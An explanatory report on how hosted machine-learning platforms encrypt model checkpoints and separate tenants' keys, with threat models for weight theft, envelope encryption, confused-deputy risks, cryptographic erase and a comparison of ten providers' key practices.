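# Encryption of Model Checkpoints and Separation of Tenants' Keys on Hosted Machine-Learning Platforms

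## Checkpoints, tenants and encryption keys

A trained machine-learning model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, plus a comparatively small program that combines them with a user's input. Companies store the weights in files called *checkpoints*, and many keep those files on machines owned by someone else. A *hosted platform* is a service that trains, fine-tunes, stores or runs models for customers on machines it controls. A company that mainly rents out graphics processors (GPUs) for AI work is a *GPU cloud*, or in the trade press a "neocloud". Each customer of a shared platform is a *tenant*. A tenant's model is therefore within reach of the platform's staff and software, and often close to other tenants' workloads. A common safeguard is to encrypt the stored files with different keys for different tenants. How well this protects a model depends on where copies of the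 files go and who may use the keys.

### What a checkpoint holds

A *checkpoint* is a file or set of files that stores a model's weights and, during training, the state needed to resume the job. Running a model requires only the weights, which usually take up 2 bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB.

A checkpoint from the middle of training is far bigger because of the optimizer, the procedure that corrects the weights after each batch of data. The usual choice for language models, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. It also works on a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, since very small corrections would vanish in 16 bits. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter in all:

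| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's first running average | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's second running average | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with checkpoints at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Resuming the training run requires the extra 840 GB, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 140 GB of weights, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under two minutes.

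Either figure may cover several files. Large training runs split the model across many GPUs, and each GPU's process writes its own piece, or shard, so one stolen file from such a run may hold only a fraction of the weights.

Many tenants never produce a full set of weights. They train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, which the platform loads on top of a shared base model. The common recipe is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) sets it out, a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x and a scaling factor α, the adapted layer computes

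h = Wx + αBAx.

The adapter has r(d + k) new numbers, compared with dk in the original matrix. When d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers for that matrix, 1/256 of the roughly 67 million in the original. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, but the base is often a model that anyone can download, and the adapter is the part trained on the tenant's own data.

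### Why a copy is worth stealing

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of that spending without paying for it.

The thief also gets the model without most of its safeguards. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy, which it also cannot recall or patch. The copy keeps the model's training to refuse certain requests, but that is easy to remove. Researchers have reversed protections in open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

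A copy of a checkpoint can also reveal some of the model's training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word when prompted with the book's first few words.

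A tenant is more likely to worry about the customer records in a fine-tuning set, and here the evidence is patchier. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries for a task whose answers did not require names. They then gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first character. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning, though both counts included only 15 different names. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count.

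Probes of that sort need only the ability to send the model text, which any paying user has. Someone who holds the checkpoint file can also train the model further. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models, up to 4 billion parameters, that had learned pairs of names and email addresses and then lost some of them during later, unrelated training. By training adapters on these models without any genuine records, they raised the share of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points. The same adapters produced no gain on a matched model that had never seen the addresses, which suggests that the weights still held some trace of them. The effect was much weaker when the pairs were arbitrary and the question gave no hint of the answer.

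Developers have their own reason to protect checkpoints, which can reveal training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got open models to repeat material from the later stages of training, which companies tend to guard as a competitive asset. Their method relied on control over the hidden formatting around a user's message. Closed models do not normally give outsiders that control, but someone with a stolen copy of the model would have it.

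Adapters raise the narrower question of whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) brings together fifteen tests for this, and comparing the adapted model with the original base model can make them more effective. If the adapter belongs to a cancer clinic, confirming that a person's record was used is enough to reveal private information about them.

### One fine-tuning job, place by place

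Security engineers sort data into three states. Data *at rest* is in storage, data *in transit* is moving over a network, and data *in use* is in memory while a processor works on it. *Encryption at rest* covers only the first. The data in a fine-tuning job passes through all three states several times.

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on its own records. It sends the records over the internet to the platform, along with the base checkpoint if it brings its own. The files go into object storage, a service that keeps files under names in "buckets". Amazon's is called S3. Some jobs read instead from a shared file system, which many machines can open at once. AWS's *Mapping of training storage paths managed by Amazon SageMaker AI*, part of the manual for Amazon's hosted platform, lists two such file systems as well as S3. The files then go to the training machine, where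 they may be copied to local disk before passing through processor memory into GPU memory, where the training happens.

The copies then multiply, because large training jobs crash and so save their state repeatedly. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected failures. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI* says that a job writes each checkpoint to a local directory. The platform copies that directory to S3 while training continues, and copies it back if the job has to restart. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes a similar process with an extra step, in which finished checkpoints move from local storage to a staging directory before they go to S3.

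Larger clusters also keep checkpoints in memory. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a system that keeps checkpoints in processor memory, replicates them to neighbouring machines and writes them to persistent storage only periodically. Such a checkpoint is hard to place in the three states because it is a stored copy held in memory, where disk encryption does not apply.

When the job ends, the platform compresses the final model and uploads it. It also uploads a second, easily forgotten folder containing any other output from the clinic's script. AWS's *SageMaker AI environment variables and the default paths for training storage locations* lists weights and gradients among the examples of what people put there. The finished model usually gets an entry in a registry, a catalogue of versions that either holds the files or points to them. Backups and old file versions can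 remain after a deletion. Logs seldom contain weights, but they can contain prompts, sample records, file locations and, if someone has been careless, passwords.

Finally, each serving machine fetches its own copy. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe in *CloakLM* how the weights then move from the host's memory to GPU memory when the service starts and stay there, unencrypted, for as long as it runs. Confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory, is an attempt to protect the weights during that time.

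### What separates one tenant from another

*Tenant isolation* is the set of measures that keep one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another. Isolation on the machines themselves has roughly three levels of strength.

A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, but it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container there. A tenant who subverts the kernel can potentially reach them all. Kubernetes, the standard software for scheduling containers, lets an operator divide a cluster into "namespaces", but these are "not designed to serve as security boundaries", according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a thin layer of software called a hypervisor isolates it from other virtual machines on the same host. A platform can also rent the tenant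 the whole physical machine.

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* rates giving each tenant a whole machine as the best and most expensive form of isolation. It recommends virtual machines for most needs, with one tenant per physical machine where possible. Even whole machines are reused, so between tenants the operator has to wipe the memory, erase the local drives and check that all the firmware is in a known good state.

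Operators can also share GPUs among tenants. Red Hat describes three arrangements: a tenant gets an entire GPU, gets a hardware partition of one with its own memory, or takes turns on one with other tenants, in which case full isolation is not guaranteed. Even when each tenant has an entire GPU, GPUs in the same server may be able to exchange data across tenants over the fast links that connect them, unless the operator partitions those links too.

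All of this concerns computation. Tenants often share one large storage service, however well their machines are separated, and permissions and keys keep them apart there.

### Envelope encryption

Platforms rarely encrypt a checkpoint directly under a tenant's main key. They use two keys. The *data key* encrypts the checkpoint itself. The *wrapping key* encrypts data keys, and normally never leaves the *key management service*, which holds wrapping keys, decides who may use them and logs each use. *Envelope encryption* means encrypting data with a data key and storing that data key encrypted under a wrapping key. Following the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, the life of one checkpoint M looks like this:

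1. Software on the training machine generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with that key: C = Enc(data key, M).
3. It sends the data key to the key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it and sends back E = Enc(wrapping key, data key).
4. It stores C and E, usually side by side, and discards the readable data key.
5. Weeks later a serving machine fetches C and E, and sends E to the key management service.
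6. The service checks whether the caller may use the wrapping key, logs the request, unwraps E and returns the data key.
7. The serving machine decrypts C with the data key and loads the model.

E can be stored next to C because E is useless to anyone who cannot get the service to perform step 6.

The second key is there partly for practical reasons. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so passing a 140 GB checkpoint through it would take more than two million requests, whereas a 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes. The small size of data keys also makes the wrapping key easy to change because, as AWS points out, the owner re-encrypts only the data keys and leaves the large files alone. Changing the wrapping key does not protect against someone who already has an unwrapped data key, in which case the owner must re-encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key. Google also advises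 using a new data key for every write and never using the same data key for two users' data.

A wrapping key can be encrypted under another key, and that key under another, but the key at the top must be readable or nothing below it can be decrypted. AWS keeps its top-level keys inside dedicated hardware modules, and they never leave those modules unencrypted.

Who makes the call in step 6 matters more than the arithmetic. On a hosted platform, the caller is usually a *service identity*, the account under which the platform's own software requests data or the use of keys, rather than a person at the clinic. That software needs the data key to train or serve the model.

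Marketing material tends to conflate customer-managed keys with per-tenant keys. A *customer-managed key* is a wrapping key that the tenant controls and can revoke, though the platform has permission to use it. After the tenant revokes it, the platform can't unwrap any more data keys, but weights already loaded onto a GPU remain there. A *per-tenant key* is a wrapping key used only for one tenant's data, whoever manages it, so a platform can give every tenant a separate key and still control all of them. A customer-managed key may not be the tenant's only key, and it may not cover every place where a checkpoint is stored.

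Encrypting a checkpoint does not always protect it. Many storage services automatically decrypt a file for any caller with permission to read it. If that permission is all a caller needs, a thief with a stolen storage password can get the model in readable form without needing a key. An *unsecured checkpoint* is therefore one stored unencrypted, or encrypted in such a way that access to the storage is enough to read it.

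## Which attackers encryption stops, and when per-tenant keys help

Encryption at rest stops an attacker who obtains the stored bytes but cannot decrypt them. Many attackers can get around it, either by getting the platform to decrypt the file for them or by reading the weights from the memory of a machine that has already decrypted them. Whether a key helps depends on where the attacker gets in and what permissions they have there.

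### Six attackers and four defences

In the table below, "provider-managed encryption" means that the provider holds the keys and its storage decrypts a file for any caller with permission to read it. The provider also manages the per-tenant key, but using that key requires a separate permission from reading the storage. With the customer-managed key, the platform has standing permission to use the key, which it normally needs to run jobs. Confidential computing relies on *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about what it is and what software it runs. The answers are deductions from how each mechanism works, not test results.

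| Attacker | Provider-managed encryption | Per-tenant key | Customer-managed key | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of disks or backups | Stops it: the keys are elsewhere | Stops it, for the same reason | Stops it, for the same reason | No help: it protects memory, not stored files |
| Outsider with a stolen storage credential | No help: storage decrypts for any permitted caller | Stops it if the credential carries no right to use the key | Same, and the tenant can revoke the key | No help, unless the key service releases keys only to attested machines |
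| Outsider with a stolen service identity | No help: the identity's job is to read tenants' files | Limits the damage if the identity serves only one tenant | No help until the tenant notices and revokes the key | Helps only if the key service also demands attestation |
| Tenant who breaks out of its container | No help: the host's memory holds readable weights | No help on that host; may protect tenants elsewhere | Same as a per-tenant key | Meant to stop it, if each tenant has its own protected memory |
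| Employee of the provider | Stops staff who only handle disks | Same, since the provider manages the key | Adds a log and an off switch, but staff who control the platform's software can still use the key | Meant to stop staff from reading memory |
| Someone with physical access to running machines | No help: the weights in memory are readable | No help | No help | Partial: it defeats simple copying of memory, but not every attack on the hardware |

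A tenant who breaks out of its container may find its neighbours' weights. If the host also stores a service identity, the intruder can steal it and become the attacker in the row above, with whatever access that identity has across the platform.

Whether encryption stops an employee depends on the employee's role. A technician who replaces failed drives sees only ciphertext, but an engineer who can change the software that loads checkpoints gains that software's access to the keys, including customer-managed ones.

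### Storage that decrypts for anyone with permission

Amazon S3 has automatically encrypted each new file with a separate data key since January 2023. For a caller who has logged in and has permission to read, there is still "no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects", according to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*. The same applies to anyone using a presigned URL, a link that includes permission to fetch a file.

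Encryption by the storage service does not stop someone with a stolen credential, because the service decrypts data for anyone who presents a valid one. Amazon's machine-learning platform uses this kind of encryption for finished models by default, according to AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption*, so a stolen credential can still expose a checkpoint that is encrypted at rest.

A key with its own permission adds a second check. Plerion (2024), a cloud-security company, demonstrated this on S3 by denying everyone permission to decrypt with a file's wrapping key. When Plerion then tried to download the file, S3 blocked the download entirely.

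Requiring separate permission to use the decryption key helps most against accounts that have broad storage rights only for convenience. It helps much less against a credential stolen from a serving machine, because software that loads models needs permission both to read the stored files and to use the key.

### One stolen identity, 1,000 tenants

Suppose a platform stores one checkpoint for each of 1,000 tenants. To start a model, its loading software fetches the checkpoint and has the key management service unwrap the data key. It does this for 480 different tenants an hour, at an even rate, and keeps each unwrapped key in memory for five minutes. At any moment it holds keys for 480 × 5/60 = 40 tenants. Five minutes is realistic, since Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes and serves models, caches keys for about that long.

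An attacker steals a service identity that the loading software uses. We assume that the attacker can already copy all 1,000 encrypted files, to isolate the effect of the keys.

With one platform key, an attacker who controls the identity can unwrap every data key, which exposes all 1,000 tenants. Giving each tenant a separate key doesn't reduce the exposure if the same identity can use all the keys, because the attacker can send the same 1,000 requests and name a different key in each.

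The count falls only in the other two designs. In one, the software takes on a different identity for each tenant, and the key service accepts that identity for that tenant's key alone. The stolen identity then opens one tenant's checkpoint. In the other, tenants hold the keys and must approve each use, so the identity opens nothing by itself. In both, an attacker who also broke into the machine and copied its memory gets the 40 cached keys. (The count assumes that the tenant whose identity the attacker stole is among the 40.)

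| Design | Tenants exposed by the identity alone | Tenants exposed if the attacker also copies the cached keys |
|---|---|---|
| One platform key | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Per-tenant keys that one identity may use for everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Per-tenant keys usable only by tenant-specific identities | 1 | 40 |
| Customer-managed keys that also need the tenant's approval | 0 | 40 |

Let A be the set of tenants whose keys the stolen identity may use without further approval, and C the set whose unwrapped keys the attacker copies from memory. Then

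tenants exposed = |A ∪ C|.

This formula does not include the number of wrapping keys. Separate keys limit a breach only if the authority to use them is also separate.

A team aiming for the third design can easily build the second. A pattern on the AWS architecture blog gives each tenant a key and lets one shared role use any key whose name begins with "customer-". Before each request, the calling service asks for temporary credentials, with a rule that limits them to one tenant. This guards well against bugs that would use the wrong tenant's key. But someone who steals the calling service's identity can name any tenant or leave out the rule, and so can still use all 1,000 tenants' keys.

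In an alternative from the company's security blog, the service no longer makes that choice. AWS issues temporary credentials only in exchange for a token that names the tenant and is signed by the login system. An attacker inside the service can act only for tenants whose tokens they capture. The login system becomes the better target, because anyone who can sign tokens can act for all 1,000 tenants. Training jobs run for days after the customer has logged off, so something has to renew their credentials. If one component does that for every tenant, an attacker who steals its identity can also act for all 1,000.

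The reverse arrangement, with one key but separate authority for each tenant, can work. In AWS's *How to secure your SaaS tenant data in DynamoDB with ABAC*, all tenants of an application share a wrapping key, but each session can use it only for data labelled with that session's tenant, so stealing one session's credentials exposes only one tenant. The sample code takes the tenant's name from the web request without checking it, which AWS says a real application must never do.

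**Cached keys.** The 40 exposed tenants in the table depend on how long the software keeps unwrapped keys. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes how NICE Actimize, which detects financial crime for hundreds of tenants, cut its key-service bill by 77% with a cache that keeps keys for an hour by default. In the example, caching keys for an hour would expose 480 tenants instead of 40.

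Caching keys only briefly limits what an attacker gets from a single copy of the memory, but an attacker who stays for an hour sees 480 tenants' keys whatever the cache setting. Running each tenant's loading software on a separate machine works better, because each cache then holds only one tenant's keys. Model platforms also have less reason to cache keys than NICE Actimize, which handles millions of small messages a day, because a platform can open even a 140 GB checkpoint with a single unwrapping request.

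**Approval.** The zero in the last row is a best case. Nobody will approve every restart of a serving machine by hand, day and night, so in practice tenants approve requests by a rule, such as a limit on requests per day. A thief's request can look exactly like a genuine one and pass. A tenant whose rule approves everything has the same protection as in the second design, with the right to revoke the key afterwards.

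An attacker could collect all 1,000 data keys, which total only 32 kilobytes, before anyone reads the log and revokes access. Copying the 1,000 checkpoints, at 140 GB each, would take about 31 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Cutting off access to the storage is therefore still worthwhile after the keys have been stolen.

### The confused deputy

An attacker who can trick a service into using its rights for the wrong tenant may not need to steal the service's identity. Security engineers call such a service a *confused deputy*. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. It also let users name a file for debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler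 overwrote it.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting on two authorities, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Software that loads checkpoints on a hosted platform is in the same position, because it has permission to read every tenant's checkpoints and individual tenants tell it which one to load.

Encryption alone doesn't help, because the deputy is allowed to decrypt. Google Cloud's *Additional authenticated data* gives the example of an online diary. Mallory copies Alice's encrypted entry into the place where the application keeps Mallory's own entries, then asks to read it. Because the entry is in Mallory's space, the application decrypts it and shows it to Mallory, who never needs the key. The equivalent on a model platform would be copying tenant A's encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key into tenant B's folder.

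The countermeasure is to bind the tenant's identifier to the ciphertext. When the platform wraps a data key for tenant A, it passes the identifier along as a label:

E = Enc(wrapping key, data key; "tenant A").

The key service will unwrap E only for a request with the same label:

Dec(wrapping key, E; "tenant A") = data key
Dec(wrapping key, E; "tenant B") = error.

If tenant B asks the platform to load the copied checkpoint, the loading software supplies "tenant B" as the label and the request fails. The label is not secret and does not strengthen the cipher.

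The software has to get the label from the tenant's verified login. A requester can lie about a label in the text of the request, and an attacker who can copy the ciphertext may also be able to copy a record stored beside it that contains the label.

Binding does little against a stolen service identity, since the thief can supply whichever label the file needs. AWS describes the label as a way of authenticating "the data, not the caller". Binding limits callers only when a key's policy ties each caller to a particular label, as in the shared-key arrangement above.

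The label can also help investigators. Amazon's key service writes it to the log in readable form, according to AWS's *Encryption context*, so the owner can see which tenants' data an attacker decrypted with a stolen identity, even if the tenants all share a key. Google's audit logs omit the label.

Platforms can put more than the tenant's name in the label. Including the file path lets the platform detect any file that someone has moved, but checkpoints also move legitimately between staging areas, registries and serving machines, and the platform would have to rewrap the data key each time. A tenant identifier stays valid through those moves but doesn't reveal that someone has replaced a tenant's new model with an old one. Adding the model's name and version lets the platform detect that replacement.

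### Deletion by destroying keys

Even without separate identities, per-tenant keys make it easier to delete a tenant's data. If the clinic from the earlier example leaves the platform, it cannot inspect the provider's disks to confirm that its checkpoints are gone from the several places where they were stored. But if every copy is encrypted under data keys that only one wrapping key can unwrap, destroying that wrapping key makes all the copies unreadable at once.

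With a shared wrapping key, the same step would also destroy the other 999 tenants' models, so the platform would instead have to find and erase every copy of the clinic's wrapped data keys, including those in backups.

Destroying an encryption key to make the data unreadable is called *cryptographic erase*. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards institute NIST, says this may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical drives. Cryptographic erase usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the files are.

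Erasing data by destroying its encryption key fails if a readable copy of the data or a usable copy of the key survives. NIST advises against this method where sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on, and warns about keys that are backed up or held by a third party for safekeeping (escrow). The final version of its guidance, published in September (NIST, 2025), added advice on when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

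Disabling a wrapping key also doesn't cut off data keys already in use. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running machine. After the owner disables the wrapping key, the machine can still use the disk because the hardware holds the unwrapped data key. The machine loses access only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

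Destroying a wrapping key does not erase unencrypted checkpoints on a training machine's local disk or weights already loaded on a GPU, so a model platform has to check for those copies too. If the clinic destroys only the key to its patient records, the model it trained on them remains, and its weights may contain traces of the records. An attacker who had already copied both the files and their unwrapped data keys can still read the files.

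### What it costs a tenant to hold the keys

An ordinary customer-managed key gives the tenant its own log and the ability to disable the key. These help if somebody is watching the log. The provider's service still encrypts and decrypts the data, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*.

A tenant gets more control by keeping the wrapping key outside the cloud. In the setup described in AWS's *External key stores*, the tenant's own system can approve or refuse every request. Amazon first encrypts with its own key and the tenant's system then encrypts the result, so neither can decrypt alone. This comes closest to the fourth design in the 1,000-tenant example. However, AWS says that for most customers, the added risk of outages and delays will outweigh the security benefit.

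Losing the key is the worst of those risks. If the tenant loses an external key, neither the tenant nor Amazon can recover anything encrypted under it. A tenant with a single fine-tuned model and no other copy is probably more likely to lose the model through careless key management than through theft.

Outages are more common and less final. AWS offers a 99.999% service level for its standard key service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but not for external key stores. Few tenants could run their own key system that reliably. A platform that cannot reach the key soon has to stop work. Fireworks AI's training jobs fail once their cached keys expire. Janini (2022), in *TDE High availability with customer-managed key for Azure SQL Databases*, explains that Microsoft's Azure SQL databases start refusing all connections within ten minutes of losing access to the key. Stopping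 a large training run this way leaves expensive GPUs idle and loses any progress since the last checkpoint.

Customer-held keys also make the provider's software rely on less commonly used code, which can fail. During an Azure outage in January 2019, Microsoft's internal code accidentally deleted some databases that used customers' own keys. Microsoft restored them from a snapshot five minutes old, so customers lost any data recorded after the snapshot, according to The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019).

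Finally, whoever controls the key can hold the data to ransom. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) reports that criminals with stolen credentials re-encrypted two organisations' S3 files under a key that only the criminals held. They used a feature that lets a customer supply a key with each request. Amazon uses the key and then discards it. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, knew of no way to recover the files without paying. But according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), victims who had set S3 to keep old versions of their files could restore them. In April 2026 Amazon switched the feature off by default for new buckets.

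Those criminals used their own key, but an intruder with administrative rights over a tenant's wrapping key could get a similar result by disabling it and demanding payment. The platform needs only the rights to wrap and unwrap data keys. If the tenant grants it nothing else, an intruder who steals the platform's identity cannot disable or delete the wrapping key, but can still use it to read the tenant's models.

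A cheaper option for a tenant that mainly fears losing its key is to generate the wrapping key itself, import it into the provider's standard key service and keep a copy. AWS recommends this to customers who must show that they control the key material, because it keeps the standard service's speed and availability. The provider's service then holds a working copy of the key, so the tenant can no longer use its own system to refuse individual requests.

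## What providers say they encrypt, and who holds the keys

Nearly every large hosted platform encrypts stored checkpoints by default. They differ mainly in who may use the keys and in how many copies of a model a tenant's own key covers, which is usually fewer than a buyer would expect.

### Ten platforms compared

Amazon runs two of the platforms in the table below. On SageMaker AI, customers run their own training code and normally keep the results in their own S3 buckets. Bedrock fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the results in a bucket that Amazon controls, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. Microsoft's counterpart to SageMaker is Azure Machine Learning, and Google's is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *CMEK* describes the key options on Google's platform.

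Fireworks AI and Together AI fine-tune and serve open-weight models, and OpenAI fine-tunes its own. Weights & Biases (W&B) stores records and files from customers' training runs. Hugging Face, best known for its public library of models, also rents out storage. CoreWeave is a large GPU cloud provider.

Some of these companies publish little about keys. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* names AES-256, the usual cipher for stored data, but not who holds the keys. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* names the same cipher. Together AI's *Privacy and security* covers data retention and private networks but doesn't mention encryption at rest. The table marks such gaps "Not stated", though a company may still have the protection and describe it in contracts or audit reports.

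| Platform | Default encryption of stored files | Holder of the default key; separate key per tenant? | What a tenant's own key can cover | What that key leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS SageMaker AI | Yes | AWS; varies by type of job | Checkpoints and other output in S3; attached storage volumes | Operating-system disks, built-in local disks, output to S3 Express One Zone |
| AWS Bedrock | Yes | AWS; per-tenant keys not stated | Fine-tuned and imported models | Training files and metrics, which follow the settings of the tenant's own bucket |
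| Microsoft Azure Machine Learning | Yes, except temporary disks | Microsoft; per-tenant keys not stated | Workspace metadata; the storage account, through a separate setting | Operating-system and temporary disks of training machines |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Yes | Google; per-tenant keys not stated | Stored and deployed model files; disks of training machines | Memory, job metadata, tuning on TPUs (Google's own AI chips) |
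| Fireworks AI | Yes | Not stated | Datasets and intermediate checkpoints of LoRA jobs | Final weights, full-parameter training, users' requests and the responses |
| W&B Dedicated Cloud | Yes | W&B; one key per customer instance, except some older ones | Database and object storage, by exception only | Not stated |
| OpenAI | AES-256 | Not stated | Customer content, apparently including fine-tuned models | Features not yet in general release, which stop working |
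| Hugging Face storage buckets | AES-256 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Together AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CoreWeave object storage | AES-256 | Not stated | Any file, if the tenant sends the key with each request | File names, tags and other metadata |

W&B gives the clearest account of per-tenant keys. It encrypts each Dedicated Cloud customer's database and object storage under a separate key, which W&B controls. Instances created on Google Cloud or Azure before August 2024 use the cloud provider's default key instead. W&B doesn't say whether each instance also has its own service identity, so outsiders can't tell whether a stolen identity would open one customer's instance or all of them.

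W&B generally refuses to let customers supply their own encryption key. It worries that another team with access to the customer's cloud account might delete the key without knowing what it is for, making the whole instance unrecoverable. W&B will consider exceptions, but accepts no liability for data lost in those cases.

CoreWeave puts that risk on the customer. A tenant who wants to use its own key must send it with every request, and CoreWeave's *About SSE-C* says the company keeps only a hash, a short value that can confirm the key but not reconstruct it. CoreWeave also caches files on the machines that use them, and says that even an administrator of such a machine cannot read the cached copy without the customer's key. But the machine has to hold the key while it decrypts, so an administrator who could read its memory then would presumably get the key too.

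CoreWeave's new buckets do not keep old versions of files until the customer turns on versioning. Versioning saved some victims of the S3 ransom attacks.

### SageMaker's many keys

A SageMaker tenant who doesn't choose any encryption keys relies on several default ones. AWS describes the default key for finished models in more than one way. Its overview of encryption at rest identifies it as S3's own key, but *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints*, also from AWS, identifies it as a default key held in the key management service for the customer's account.

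The difference would matter if someone made a bucket public by mistake. With S3's own keys, S3 decrypts files for anyone who has permission to read them, so strangers could download a readable model. With the account's default key, their downloads should fail, because AWS does not let customers share that key with other accounts. A tenant can be sure which key is used by naming one of its own in the job request.

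During the job, checkpoints also sit on a storage volume attached to the training machine. If the tenant doesn't specify a key, SageMaker encrypts the volume with a *transient key* and discards that key immediately afterwards. AWS doesn't explain how the job can still read the volume. Presumably the host keeps an unwrapped data key in memory for as long as the machine runs.

Once the machine is gone, nobody, including Amazon, should be able to decrypt the volume. For a disposable training machine, this is arguably better than a customer-managed key, which outlives the job, so someone could misuse it later. The tenant loses the log of key use but little control, because disabling a wrapping key doesn't cut off a disk already in use. Amazon gives a longer-lived key to notebooks, the interactive machines on which people write and test code. SageMaker saves a snapshot of the disk whenever a user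 stops a notebook, and discarding the key would make the snapshot useless.

Some disks do not accept a tenant's key. Amazon always encrypts the operating-system disk under its own key, according to AWS's *Key Management*. Some machine types also have built-in local disks, which a hardware module on the machine encrypts, and a tenant who picks one of these types cannot specify a key for its storage. Amazon's large GPU machines generally have such disks. A company whose rules require its own key on every copy of a model may therefore be unable to use the fastest machines.

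**Keys for a single job.** SageMaker's most careful encryption design is for a newer service, multi-turn reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards over a series of steps. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes a default key that Amazon owns and an optional customer-managed key, which covers the trained adapter, the checkpoints needed to resume training and the records of what the model did.

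If the tenant chooses its own key, SageMaker receives a *grant*, a permission to use the key for one job's data. SageMaker labels each data key with the job's identifier, so it cannot use one job's grant to decrypt another job's data keys. A job that resumes from an earlier checkpoint gets a second grant, which lets SageMaker decrypt the earlier job's data but not write anything new. Both grants end with the job, and SageMaker does not cache data keys.

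An attacker who later stole the service's identity would therefore have no standing permission for finished jobs. This access is narrower than that of the per-tenant identities in the 1,000-tenant example. However, the job saves its output to the tenant's bucket under a role the tenant supplies, and that role keeps its rights to the key until the tenant removes them.

Bedrock can't limit its access this way because it has to load a custom model whenever somebody uses it. Its main grant lasts until the customer deletes the model. Bedrock also stores a small piece of ciphertext beside the model and tests whether the caller's role can decrypt it, so callers need permission to use both the model and the key.

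### Unencrypted traffic between training machines

Training a large model takes several machines, which constantly exchange updates. SageMaker does not encrypt this traffic unless the customer asks for encryption, according to AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption*. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* says the machines usually exchange information about the model, such as its weights, rather than the training data.

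An attacker would have to be inside Amazon's network or the private network around the job to intercept the traffic, so interception is probably a smaller risk than a leaked storage password. AWS warns that encrypting the traffic can lengthen training and raise the bill, depending on how much the machines communicate, but gives no figure. Jobs on one machine are unaffected. AWS calls encrypting this traffic best practice for healthcare, but the clinic from the earlier example would still have to switch it on.

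Similarly, CoreWeave does not by default encrypt traffic between a tenant's programs and the cache on its machines, or between caches on different machines. It relies on dividing up the network to keep other tenants away. If a serving program loaded a checkpoint through the cache, the weights would travel over these connections.

### Azure's separate settings

A customer-managed key for an Azure Machine Learning workspace covers metadata, such as job histories and model names, but doesn't by itself protect the models that the workspace produces. Job output goes to a storage account in the customer's own subscription, which Microsoft encrypts under its own keys until the customer changes a separate setting on that account.

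The customer can also choose where the metadata is stored. In the older arrangement, Microsoft creates dedicated storage for it in the customer's subscription. In the cheaper one, Microsoft keeps many customers' metadata in shared storage and encrypts each document under its owner's key, but this metadata describes the models and does not include their weights.

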